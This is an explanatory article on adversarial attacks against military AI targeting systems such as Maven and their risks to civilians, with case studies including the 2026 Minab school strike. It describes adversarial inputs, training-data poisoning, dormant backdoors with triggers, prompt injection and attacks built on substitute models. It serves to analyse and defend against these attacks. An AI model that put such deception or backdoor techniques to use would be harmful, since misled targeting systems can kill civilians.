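# Adversarial attacks on military AI systems and the harm they can do to civilians

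## What are AI targeting and surveillance systems, and what counts as an attack on one?

Armed forces use AI to recognise objects in imagery, track people, combine intelligence from many sources and propose targets. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it produce wrong results, either by deceiving it while it runs or by corrupting it before it enters service. Computer scientists have studied such attacks on civilian image-recognition software for more than a decade. In war, they can lead to an air strike on the wrong building, the detention of the wrong person or a failure to give warning, and the victims may be civilians whom neither side meant to harm.

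The deployer is the side that uses the AI system, and the adversary is the side that tries to deceive or corrupt it. In the law of war, the "attacker" is whoever carries out a strike. If a deployer's forces fire on the wrong place because an adversary deceived their system, the deployer is legally the attacker.

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" is the whole Pentagon programme, including its image-recognition models, while the Smart System is the platform where users view and act on the results. The platform is a decision-support system,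 meaning software that merges data and proposes targets or actions for a human to approve.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army is hunting for a lorry-mounted missile launcher, and one is parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town.

Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts collect the raw data. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably. People could not review all this data by eye. An executive of one commercial satellite company estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

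A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise things in pictures, examines the images first. It marks where an object seems to be (detection) and gives the object a label such as "launcher" or "lorry" (classification), usually with a confidence score. The model computes this score from the image, and it may not match the real odds that a launcher is there. Maven displays the detection inside a yellow box, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

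A single detection is weak evidence, so the software displays it on one map with radar tracks, intercepted messages, written reports and older intelligence records. Large language models, which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, help analysts search this material and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defence officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

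Targeting also draws on surveillance of people. Face-recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. The company Clearview AI, which claims to hold 2 billion face images taken from Russian social media, has offered its service to Ukraine, though *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls its overall reliability unclear. Phone metadata record which phones contacted each other, when, and from roughly where, but not what was said. Several weeks of these records show where a person sleeps, whom he meets and when he leaves his routine. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) lists data brokers (firms that sell personal data in bulk) and social media among Maven's sources, and describes how AI lets the military piece together people's movements, associations and habits at scale. A phone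 that keeps turning up near launchers may belong to a driver in the missile unit or to the man who delivers the unit's bread.

In the next step, target nomination, the system proposes the launcher as a target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to nearby civilians and buildings. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The one weapon available has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its damage estimate, and the officers must weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

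Analysts, a legal adviser and a commander review the proposal. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on them. Distinction means that they may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality means that they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution means that they must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the strike if the target turns out not to be a lawful one. All three judgements rest on information that has already passed through a lot of software, and whether human review reliably catches mistakes in that information is a separate question.

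Once a human approves, Maven can pass the target data and fire order straight to an artillery unit's control system (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Drones and satellites then record the result, and the damage reports feed the next list of targets.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which had an automatic mode that operators could switch on. In that mode, the systems could engage incoming missiles by following rules written by experts.

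The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" before anyone uses them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think leaving out decision-support systems is a mistake, because the software shapes the choice before a human is involved. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Both claims can be true of the same strike, because a commander may personally approve every target but choose only from those the software suggested.

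An adversary may be able to misdirect an autonomous weapon just by misleading its onboard model. A false result from a decision-support system still has to get past reviewers, but one system may serve a whole theatre of war, so a single fault can affect many more strikes.

### Maven in 2026

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. That help could have been anything from finding a target to formatting the order, and these totals don't show how many targets the software was first to propose.

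According to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a stable place in the budget. An agreement dated 1 October lets every Marine Corps command use it, including the reserves. Anthropic's Claude had been Maven's language model, but the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other companies have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would provide Maven's model.

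The Pentagon prefers to measure Maven's success by the labour it saves. With Maven, about 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. These figures don't measure how often the detections are right. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. Those numbers are second-hand and two years old, so they are a poor guide to the models that US forces used over Iran. But they do show how much a change in the scene can affect accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

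### How a model learns, and why that leaves an opening

Early decision-support systems ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train models on data instead, a change that Wood and colleagues trace. For image recognition, people collect many thousands of pictures and label each one: launcher, lorry, bus. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training software feeds in a picture, compares the output with the human label, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over and over. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

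(1/N) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is one of N training pictures, yᵢ its label, f the model, and L a measure of how far the output lies from the label.

No one defines a launcher in this procedure. The trained model uses whatever features happened to distinguish one label from another in the training pictures, which may include the shape of the missile tube. If most of the launchers in those pictures stood on sand, the model may also use the sand, and it will then do worse on a launcher in a snowy wood.

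One way an adversary can exploit this dependence on data is to change the images the model receives in use, without altering the model itself. An object or scene designed to do this is called an adversarial input. It supplies or hides the patterns the model relies on, which may be quite different from the features a person would look at. A person might therefore still recognise a launcher under a disguise that defeats the software, or see nothing odd about a bus that the software marks as a launcher.

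The adversary can also attack the model before deployment by tampering with the training images, the labels or the parameters, which is called poisoning. One form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Tests without the trigger would not reveal it, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

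An adversary can also feed false information to a model that works correctly. A transmitter might broadcast a false position, or invented social media posts might report soldiers at the warehouse. The software combines these with its other data and produces a conclusion that would be reasonable if the reports were true. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows text hidden in a document as if it were an instruction from the user. False information and deceptive inputs overlap (Rosen and Anderson-Samways count false sensor data among the misleading inputs), but they need different remedies, because a better image model doesn't protect against false reports.

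### Error, hack or attack on the model

Most wrong results occur without an adversary. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on the first day of the Iran campaign a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, retells Bloomberg's account of it. According to that account, the site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to that database. The old classification passed through Maven and then through several human reviews. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Nothing in this account suggests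 that anyone set out to deceive the Americans, so the strike counts as an error rather than an adversarial attack.

In a conventional hack, someone steals a password or exploits a flaw in the code, then copies, deletes or alters what is on the computer, such as a list of targets. AI need not be involved. In 2025 the US Army warned of this kind of weakness in a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the military drone maker Anduril. The Army could not tell whether unauthorised users were able to reach the system's applications and data, though it has apparently reduced the problem since.

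An adversary may be able to attack a model or its data without breaking into a computer. If the adversary disguises a vehicle or posts a false message, the deployer's computers keep working as designed, and a security team has no intrusion to find. Hacking and poisoning can also overlap, as when a spy breaks into a contractor's network to alter training images. An attack differs from an error in intent, which is hard to establish afterwards because a planted record can look identical to an out-of-date one.

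### What the adversary wants, knows and can reach

An adversary's most common aim is probably to hide a real military target by causing a false negative, in which the system misses the target or mistakes it for something else. It may instead want false positives, so that the deployer wastes missiles on things that are not military targets. A more ruthless adversary might try to direct a strike at particular people, or at a place whose destruction would disgrace the deployer. Or an adversary may only want officers to stop trusting their software, because they then lose the speed they bought it for.

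How precisely an adversary can do any of this depends partly on what it knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, it can at most submit inputs and observe results. Armed forces keep their models secret, so an adversary would normally need espionage or captured equipment to carry out a white-box attack. Secrecy offers limited protection, however, because an adversary can train a substitute model on similar pictures and design its deception against that. Such deceptions sometimes also fool the original, because models trained on similar data tend to pick up similar regularities. Commercial language models are more exposed because anyone with an account can experiment on the public version, even if the version on a classified network behaves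 somewhat differently.

Attackers are also limited by which parts of a system they can reach. Anyone who controls the ground in front of a camera, even the poorest militia, can change what it records. Open data streams are nearly as easy to enter, such as the social media posts and ship identification signals that MetaConstellation, another Palantir platform, takes in. Training data and model parameters are harder to reach. They are held along a long supply chain of contractors, labelling firms and suppliers of ready-made models. Maven can also take in detections from other companies' AI systems, so a weakness in a supplier's model can affect the deployer's picture of the battlefield without anyone tampering with Maven itself. The deployer's own classified networks are the hardest to reach, and an intruder there could do the most precise damage. A state intelligence service might be able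 to break in, but most armed groups would have to rely on tarpaulins, phones and social media accounts.

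## How would a deceived system lead to civilians being harmed?

An adversary that deceives a targeting system usually wants a military advantage, and the danger to civilians depends largely on which error would give it that advantage. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) classifies deceptions by what the adversary would gain from each kind of error. Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, assumes that the adversary is trying to win a war rather than to spread terror or make money.

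### What the adversary gains from each error

An adversary may try to turn the deployer's weapons on the deployer's own forces, which Kwik calls a military false positive. He imagines a poisoned autonomous weapon that classifies the deployer's tanks as the adversary's and fires on them. If a system has a remote operator, the adversary might distort the picture on the screen to trick the operator into approving a strike on a friendly compound. Such attacks destroy the deployer's equipment without using the adversary's ammunition. Tanks and compounds are often in towns, and a missile that hits a tank in a village street may also kill people in the nearest houses.

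In a civilian false positive, the system marks civilians as targets. Kwik gives a fictional example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, prints turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles. A vendor hands them out at the Friday market, and the guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a similar turtle, which Google's image classifier labelled as a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they turned it round. They did not test a weapon, and the attack in Kwik's example would work only if the guns fired on that label without anyone checking it.

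Beta benefits from the massacre because the press coverage forces Alpha to withdraw all its sentry guns, which had worked well until then. Kwik adds that such an incident could turn local people against an occupying army or weaken support for the war abroad. The tactic would also be cheap, since a few technicians with a printer could neutralise weapons worth millions.

Often the adversary only needs the deployer to shoot at something else. In this kind of attack, called an agnostic false positive, the adversary doesn't care whether the system fires at a bus or a tree, as long as its own tank survives. It might hang banners on buildings to draw a drone swarm's fire while its column advances. Kwik compares this to Britain's use of false intelligence in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. In a town, this indifference may be as dangerous to civilians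 as an intent to harm them, because most things a system could mistake for a target are civilian.

An adversary that wants to hide will try to cause a false negative. It might sew a pattern onto its soldiers' uniforms that stops the system detecting them, or poison the system so that it classifies anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, and then issue sunglasses to its troops. The soldiers could then walk up to an autonomous tank and destroy it. Kwik sees little added risk to civilians because the weapon fires less. That is reasonable for an attacking weapon, but less so for a system that protects a town. If the software misses a launcher in the woods, nobody warns the town before the missile lands. The deployer may also start accepting detections with lower confidence scores, which would reveal some of the hidden soldiers but cause more false alarms.

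An adversary can cause some false negatives by exploiting the deployer's efforts to obey the law. If the deployer calls off strikes when its software counts too many civilians near a target, an adversary could make the software report dozens of people on the empty roof of a weapons store. This would endanger civilians later, if officers learned that such counts are often false and stopped believing the true ones. Soldiers could weaken trust in the red cross in the same way by wearing a pattern that makes software classify them as aid workers.

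The crudest strategy is to reduce the system's accuracy in general, which Kwik calls a random drop. Smoke has this effect on a laser-guided bomb, which may still hit its target but may also land in a field or a populated area. The adversary doesn't mind which, because it mainly wants the deployer to stop trusting the system and withdraw it. Until then, the system keeps making mistakes that nobody chose. Drone swarms could be especially erratic. An adversary might slip a few of its own drones into a swarm to send false messages to the others. Because a swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, it might be impossible for either side to predict the outcome.

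More precise errors are harder for an adversary to produce. Kwik suggests that making a system attack friendly tanks while ignoring enemy soldiers might take a backdoor. A printed patch, by contrast, may be enough to hide someone. Most armed groups would find it easier to cause errors they can't control than to direct a strike at a chosen house. The turtle story is the most shocking of these scenarios, but probably not the most likely.

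### Aim, side effect or accident

An adversary can use the same technique with very different degrees of intent to harm civilians. Kwik borrows three of these from criminal law, under which an adversary may act purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Beta acted purposely, because it used the turtles to get villagers killed. An adversary acts knowingly if it makes a tank fire on the tank's own column in a crowded street, because it aims only to destroy the column but knows that bystanders will probably die.

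An adversary is reckless when it can see the danger but doesn't know whether anyone will be hurt. Kwik describes a weapon that guards convoys against ambush by shooting at people who seem to threaten them. If an adversary degrades this weapon's accuracy specifically in built-up areas, it can expect the weapon to shoot some civilians, even if it only wanted to stop the convoys.

Other harm is closer to an accident. Suppose an adversary poisons a model so that it reports higher confidence and opens fire more readily, but the deployer won't use the system until next month, in a place it has not yet chosen. The adversary can't know who, if anyone, will be in front of the weapon. It usually can't inspect the results either. Soldiers in a patterned uniform may notice that the system doesn't fire on them without learning what label it gave them. A pattern designed on a substitute model might therefore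 cause a different error in the real one without the adversary finding out, and the wrong people might end up near it. These distinctions matter mainly for deciding who is legally responsible.

### Harm through estimates, watchlists and shared models

A strike can hit the right target and still kill civilians whom the software failed to count. Before a planned strike, many armed forces prepare a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage a given weapon would cause.

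Estimates of civilian presence are weak even when nobody interferes with the system. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that an estimate describes a single moment, and no standard procedure checks whether the scene has changed before the strike. The estimates also rely on a general statistical model of where people are, although war disrupts their habits. Investigators have confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting where the military believed nobody was left. Armed forces also do not use the results of real strikes to correct their models.

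If software counts the civilians near a target, an adversary can make the count less accurate. Patterns printed on T-shirts have already prevented person-detection software from detecting the wearers, as a photograph in the Lieber Institute article shows. An adversary that wanted to disgrace the military using the software might use such patterns to hide the residents of a block of flats beside a real target. If the software counted four people there instead of thirty, the commander might approve a bombing that he would otherwise have refused. The same could happen without a plot against the residents if a general drop in accuracy made the software miss people of every kind.

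The choice of training data can add to this risk. Devitt (2022), writing on moral responsibility for civilian harm, warns that if engineers spend most of their effort on classifying military targets and little on protected objects, the system will not give civilians priority. If a model's training images include few ambulances, a small adversarial change may be enough to make it miss one.

Deceived surveillance systems can harm people far from any battlefield. Specially made glasses can cause face-recognition software to identify the wearer as someone else, perhaps a person on a watchlist. If a fighter wore them past a camera, the records might show a man who was at home at the time. Soldiers might then detain that man at a checkpoint, or analysts might add the sighting to the evidence for a strike on his house. The effect of the glasses is established, but the rest is conjecture. Outsiders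 would be less likely to notice a wrongful detention than a bombed building, and the prisoner might never learn that a false match led to his detention.

The scale of the harm also depends on how many machines run the same model. Copies of a model make the same mistake about the same picture, whereas human observers tend to make different ones. Kwik warns that a backdoor in a shared base model could give an adversary brief control over the deployer's whole fleet. A shared model also makes checking one sensor against another less reliable. If two independent systems each mistook a certain bus for a launcher 1 per cent of the time, they would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If both ran the same model on similar images, the second would usually repeat the first one's error, and an officer might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

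A deceived decision-support system can harm civilians by misleading the person who uses it. An adversary might poison a language model so that it recommends one option too often, and an officer who trusts the advice then orders the strike. The cause is harder to trace afterwards because neither the model nor the adversary fired the weapon.

### The same errors without an adversary

Most of these errors already kill civilians without any deception. The best evidence comes from *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a report by CNA, a non-profit that runs a federally funded research centre for the US Navy. The report covers more than 2,000 real incidents from 20 years of military operations, each of which involved at least one of twelve pathways to harm. The pathways fall under either misidentification, where forces attack civilians they mistake for a military target, or collateral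 damage, where forces attack a real target and harm civilians nearby.

Before CNA's work, US forces in Afghanistan assumed that nearly all civilian deaths were collateral damage. Lewis and Ilachinski blame this assumption for the failure of efforts to reduce the toll between 2006 and 2008. They found that in about half the incidents, the forces had deliberately attacked civilians they mistook for combatants. More accurate bombs don't prevent such deaths, because the bombs are aimed at the civilians.

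Lewis and Ilachinski describe two ways that forces misidentify civilians. One is misperception, when civilians look or behave like a threat. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected that they were burying a bomb. The crew had time to look from another angle, saw that the figures were children, and held fire. The other is misassociation, when forces attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people. For instance, a drone tracking a fighter's car may switch to a civilian's car by mistake when the two cars pass close together.

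The 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 civilians, began with a mix-up of the second kind. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a controller on the ground gave an aircraft's crew the coordinates of a T-shaped building, but the crew found only an open field there. They saw another T-shaped building 400 metres away, which was the hospital, and the controller cleared them to fire, thinking they were describing the intended target.

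Collateral damage also takes several forms. Civilians may be inside a building when planners make their estimate, move in afterwards, or walk into the target area moments before impact. This last case was a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before they fire and lose sight of the surroundings. A weapon may also miss, damage a neighbouring building, or set off explosives stored at the target. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a separate study of the US counterterrorism campaign, uses very similar categories.

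All of these mechanisms can occur without an adversary deceiving anyone. CNA does not say this, but it follows from the mechanisms. An adversary can still cause some of them by deceiving a model. A turtle that a model classifies as a rifle causes a misperception, a false face match causes a misassociation, and a pattern that hides residents leaves civilians out of the estimate. Weapon faults and secondary explosions have little to do with image recognition, so deceiving a model would rarely cause them.

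CNA's figures can't show how much harm deception would add. Lewis and colleagues note that the incidents are mostly cases of unintended harm and come mainly from counterterrorism and counterinsurgency campaigns, in which US forces had largely secure communications. A large war against another state might produce a different mix of incidents.

CNA's incidents show why one deception might be enough to harm civilians. Most had several causes. Lewis and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They found four recurring kinds of failure: information didn't reach the people who needed it, forces knew too little about where civilians were, they made false assumptions, or they overlooked safer options.

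A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the US evacuation, involved several of these failures. Intelligence analysts were looking for a suicide bomber's vehicle, and a car of the suspected type stopped at what they took for an Islamic State safe house. The driver handed over a black bag. Later the analysts saw containers in the car that they thought might hold explosives. The driver was in fact an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians. The military had also failed to see children outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). According to Lewis and colleagues, the strike was approved partly because of a misunderstanding about how sure the analysts were.

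An adversary could have set off this whole chain by supplying one false clue and relying on the deployer's existing weaknesses for the rest. Poor knowledge of civilian life makes this easier. When a military network has no record of a building, a false report of a threat there becomes the only information about it. If the network already lists the building as a clinic, the report conflicts with the record, and someone has to resolve the conflict.

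AI could also prevent some of these deaths. CNA thinks it could at least partly address all twelve pathways, for example by warning operators when people enter the target area, when the scene no longer matches the one in the estimate, or when a drone has started to follow a different car. Australian forces have run field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross. But such a warning system also relies on trained models. If an adversary hides people from it, the operator gets no warning and may therefore assume the area is clear.

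### How a few more false alarms change a target list

Most objects in a landscape are civilian, so an adversary who raises a system's false-alarm rate only slightly can fill its target list with civilian objects mistaken for military ones.

A system examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are military. It detects 90 per cent of the military objects and wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of the others:

- True nominations: 50 × 0.90 = 45
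- False nominations: 9,950 × 0.001 ≈ 10

About 10 of the 55 nominations are false, or 18 per cent. Now an adversary's deception raises the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, while the detection rate stays the same:

- True nominations: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- False nominations: 9,950 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 100 of the 145 nominations (69 per cent) are now false. Yet the system still classifies almost 99 per cent of all objects correctly, compared with 99.85 per cent before. A commander who heard only the overall accuracy might not realise that most of the target list was wrong.

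In general, for N objects of which M are military, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the false share of the list is

f(N − M) / [ f(N − M) + dM ]

Under this formula, the share of nominations that are false rises sharply as real targets become rarer. If only 5 of the 10,000 objects were military, 69 per cent of the nominations would be false even without deception. This could happen late in a campaign, when the deployer has destroyed most of the obvious targets but keeps searching the same towns. Hiding targets also raises the false share. If the adversary halved the detection rate in the original example to 45 per cent, about 31 per cent of nominations would be false. The list would still contain about 10 civilian objects, so hiding targets would put more civilians at risk only if the deployer responded by lowering its standards.

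A longer list also leaves less time for each check. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each nomination, they need just over nine hours for 55 and about 24 hours for 145. To finish the longer list in nine hours, they would have to decide on each nomination in under four minutes.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but those caused by an adversary would not be. The adversary could produce the extra 90 by affecting only about 90 objects, and it could choose which ones and where. Some might be empty sheds, where a strike would kill nobody, while others might be full buses. Reviewers would also reject many of the false nominations, but if they caught nine out of ten in both cases, about ten wrong targets would get through with the attack, compared with one without it.

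## Has it happened?

Adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to DARPA's *SABER*, an undated page on the Pentagon research agency's programme to test battlefield AI against such attacks. As early as 2014, researchers showed that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. Later work confirmed that poisoning and adversarial patches are risks in theory, but researchers usually tested them in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA describes the risk to fielded systems as largely unknown.

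Attacks may also have happened without becoming public. DARPA says the ability to check deployed military systems for these weaknesses is still limited, so a deployer might not notice a successful deception. An adversary that knew its deception had worked would have good reason to keep it secret, because a deployer that found out could retrain the model.

To confirm that such a deception killed civilians, investigators would have to show that an adversary set out to deceive the system, that the deception caused the wrong output, and that civilians died because a person or weapon acted on that output. None of the incidents below meets all these conditions. In some, an adversary deceived a targeting method that didn't use AI, or deceived a machine but no civilians are known to have died. In others, civilians died or came close to danger because of false information, but there is no known adversary.

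### False reports, swapped SIM cards and a disputed tip

The British deception that Kwik mentions is the clearest historical precedent. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The launch crews couldn't see where the bombs landed, so German intelligence asked its agents in Britain, not knowing that the British controlled them. The agents' reports suggested that the bombs were flying too far. If the crews shortened the range in response, more bombs would fall south-east of the city centre, where fewer people lived. Some ministers objected that this meant choosing which civilians would die. The effect of the reports is uncertain, because many bombs were already falling short.

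The V-1's simple autopilot worked as designed, but the British deceived the people who corrected its aim, much as false reports might deceive the users of a decision-support system today. The deception also put British civilians at risk, in the hope that fewer would die overall.

Insurgents have misled forces that choose targets by tracking phones. In 2014 the news site The Intercept quoted a former US drone operator who said that American forces often tracked a SIM card without confirming who was carrying the phone. He said some Taliban leaders knew this and had their men mix up their SIM cards at meetings so that each left with someone else's. Others didn't know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends or relatives. He was sure that innocent people had died because of this tracking method. But location data alone can't distinguish a SIM card swapped to mislead the Americans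 from one in a borrowed phone, so it can't show how many of those deaths, if any, resulted from deception.

A false tip may have led an advanced military to kill dozens of civilians in Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan, though no AI system is known to have played a part. US and Afghan troops raided the village on the night of 21–22 August 2008, and a US gunship fired on the houses. The United Nations counted about 90 dead civilians, whereas a US military inquiry counted 33, along with 22 militants. Afghan officials said that a local rival had given the Americans false information, and an Afghan court later sentenced a man to death for it. The US inquiry concluded that the troops had fired in self-defence at real militants. Even if the Afghan officials were right, the informant seems to have been settling a private feud rather than fighting for the Taliban.

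### Camouflage, tyres and false positions

A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and he didn't separate the effect of camouflage from that of smoke, distance or a poor camera. It suggests that false negatives are routine in combat, and that ordinary camouflage can cause them even if nobody has studied the model.

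Russia may have used car tyres to stop computer-vision models from recognising its bombers. Satellite images from 2023 showed tyres spread over the wings of parked bombers, and many observers took them for crude armour against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a different explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. If that was Russia's purpose, the tyres are an adversarial input in actual military use. But an American official's explanation doesn't prove what Russia intended, and there is no public record of a missile missing a bomber because of the tyres. Ukrainian drones hit bombers with tyres on their wings in June 2025, but human pilots were helping to steer the drones, so the raid wasn't a fair test of whether tyres can fool computer vision.

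Tyres on a parked bomber pose little danger to civilians, because a weapon that fails to recognise the aircraft will probably hit the airfield or nothing. The danger would be greater if the weapon then searched for another target, especially near a town.

There is better evidence that a deliberate pattern can affect a finished civilian product. Kwik cites a 2019 demonstration in which the Chinese technology company Tencent hid an adversarial input in the picture on a roadside television screen, causing passing Tesla cars to switch on their windscreen wipers. Tencent's team chose the time and equipment, and did not have to make the attack work in combat.

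Armed forces also spoof satellite navigation. The genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with false ones that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. In 2024 news organisations reported that Ukraine was diverting Russian attack drones this way and that some had ended up in Belarus. Spoofing has repeatedly deceived weapons in wartime, although a navigation receiver is not a trained model.

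A drone diverted by spoofing still carries its warhead, and the people who spoofed it may not control where it comes down. It could hit a farmhouse that nobody targeted. But it might have hit a block of flats if they had left it alone, so a full account of the harm would have to include any people the spoofing saved. That comparison is difficult because nobody can observe where the drone would otherwise have gone.

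### The school in Minab

The US strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows that a modern targeting process can fail to correct false information. The site's record was out of date, and an analyst's correction never reached the main targeting database. No one is known to have planted the false information.

News organisations have published death tolls ranging from about 150 to about 180. AP (2026) reports that Iranian state media gave a figure of about 150 the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more in March. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Klare's figure of more than 170 falls within this range.

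The most reliable count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war. Airwars spent months confirming identities, AP reports, and named 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total at 157 to 168, and the upper figure matches the Iranian state's count.

A local prosecutor's total is 156, but the breakdown in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) adds up to 155: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. The difference is probably a teacher's unborn child, who is included in a nearly identical list from the Iranian agency Mehr News, in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. The prosecutor still lists three fewer children than Airwars.

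The building was recognisable as a school in satellite images years before the strike. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, says that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the pitch. Perhaps the officials' imagery was older or less detailed than reported, or nobody recognised what it showed.

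The military had also cut back the staff who might have caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the school site, although the rules didn't require such a review. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which cover hospitals, schools and other protected sites. He said people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

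How much AI contributed is less certain than some headlines suggest. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people and that the initial speculation about AI had been wrong. Bloomberg's sources later said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The sources could not explain why the staff expected this.

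These accounts are compatible. Some people failed to correct the record, and others may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would check it, which would be automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both Palantir and Bloomberg's sources are right, staff relied on a check the company had never promised. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes the finding of heavy reliance on AI to the Pentagon's internal investigation, but it relies on what officials told Bloomberg, not on a published report.

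The US government has officially disclosed very little:

- In March a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The official had no authority to speak publicly.
- In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". According to Shalev, he also conceded that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.
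- In June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", and Hegseth said the report would come out at the right time.
- In September the United States had still not said whether it used AI in this strike, according to Arab News. Cooper had confirmed only that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign.
- In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to hold the report back until after the midterm elections.

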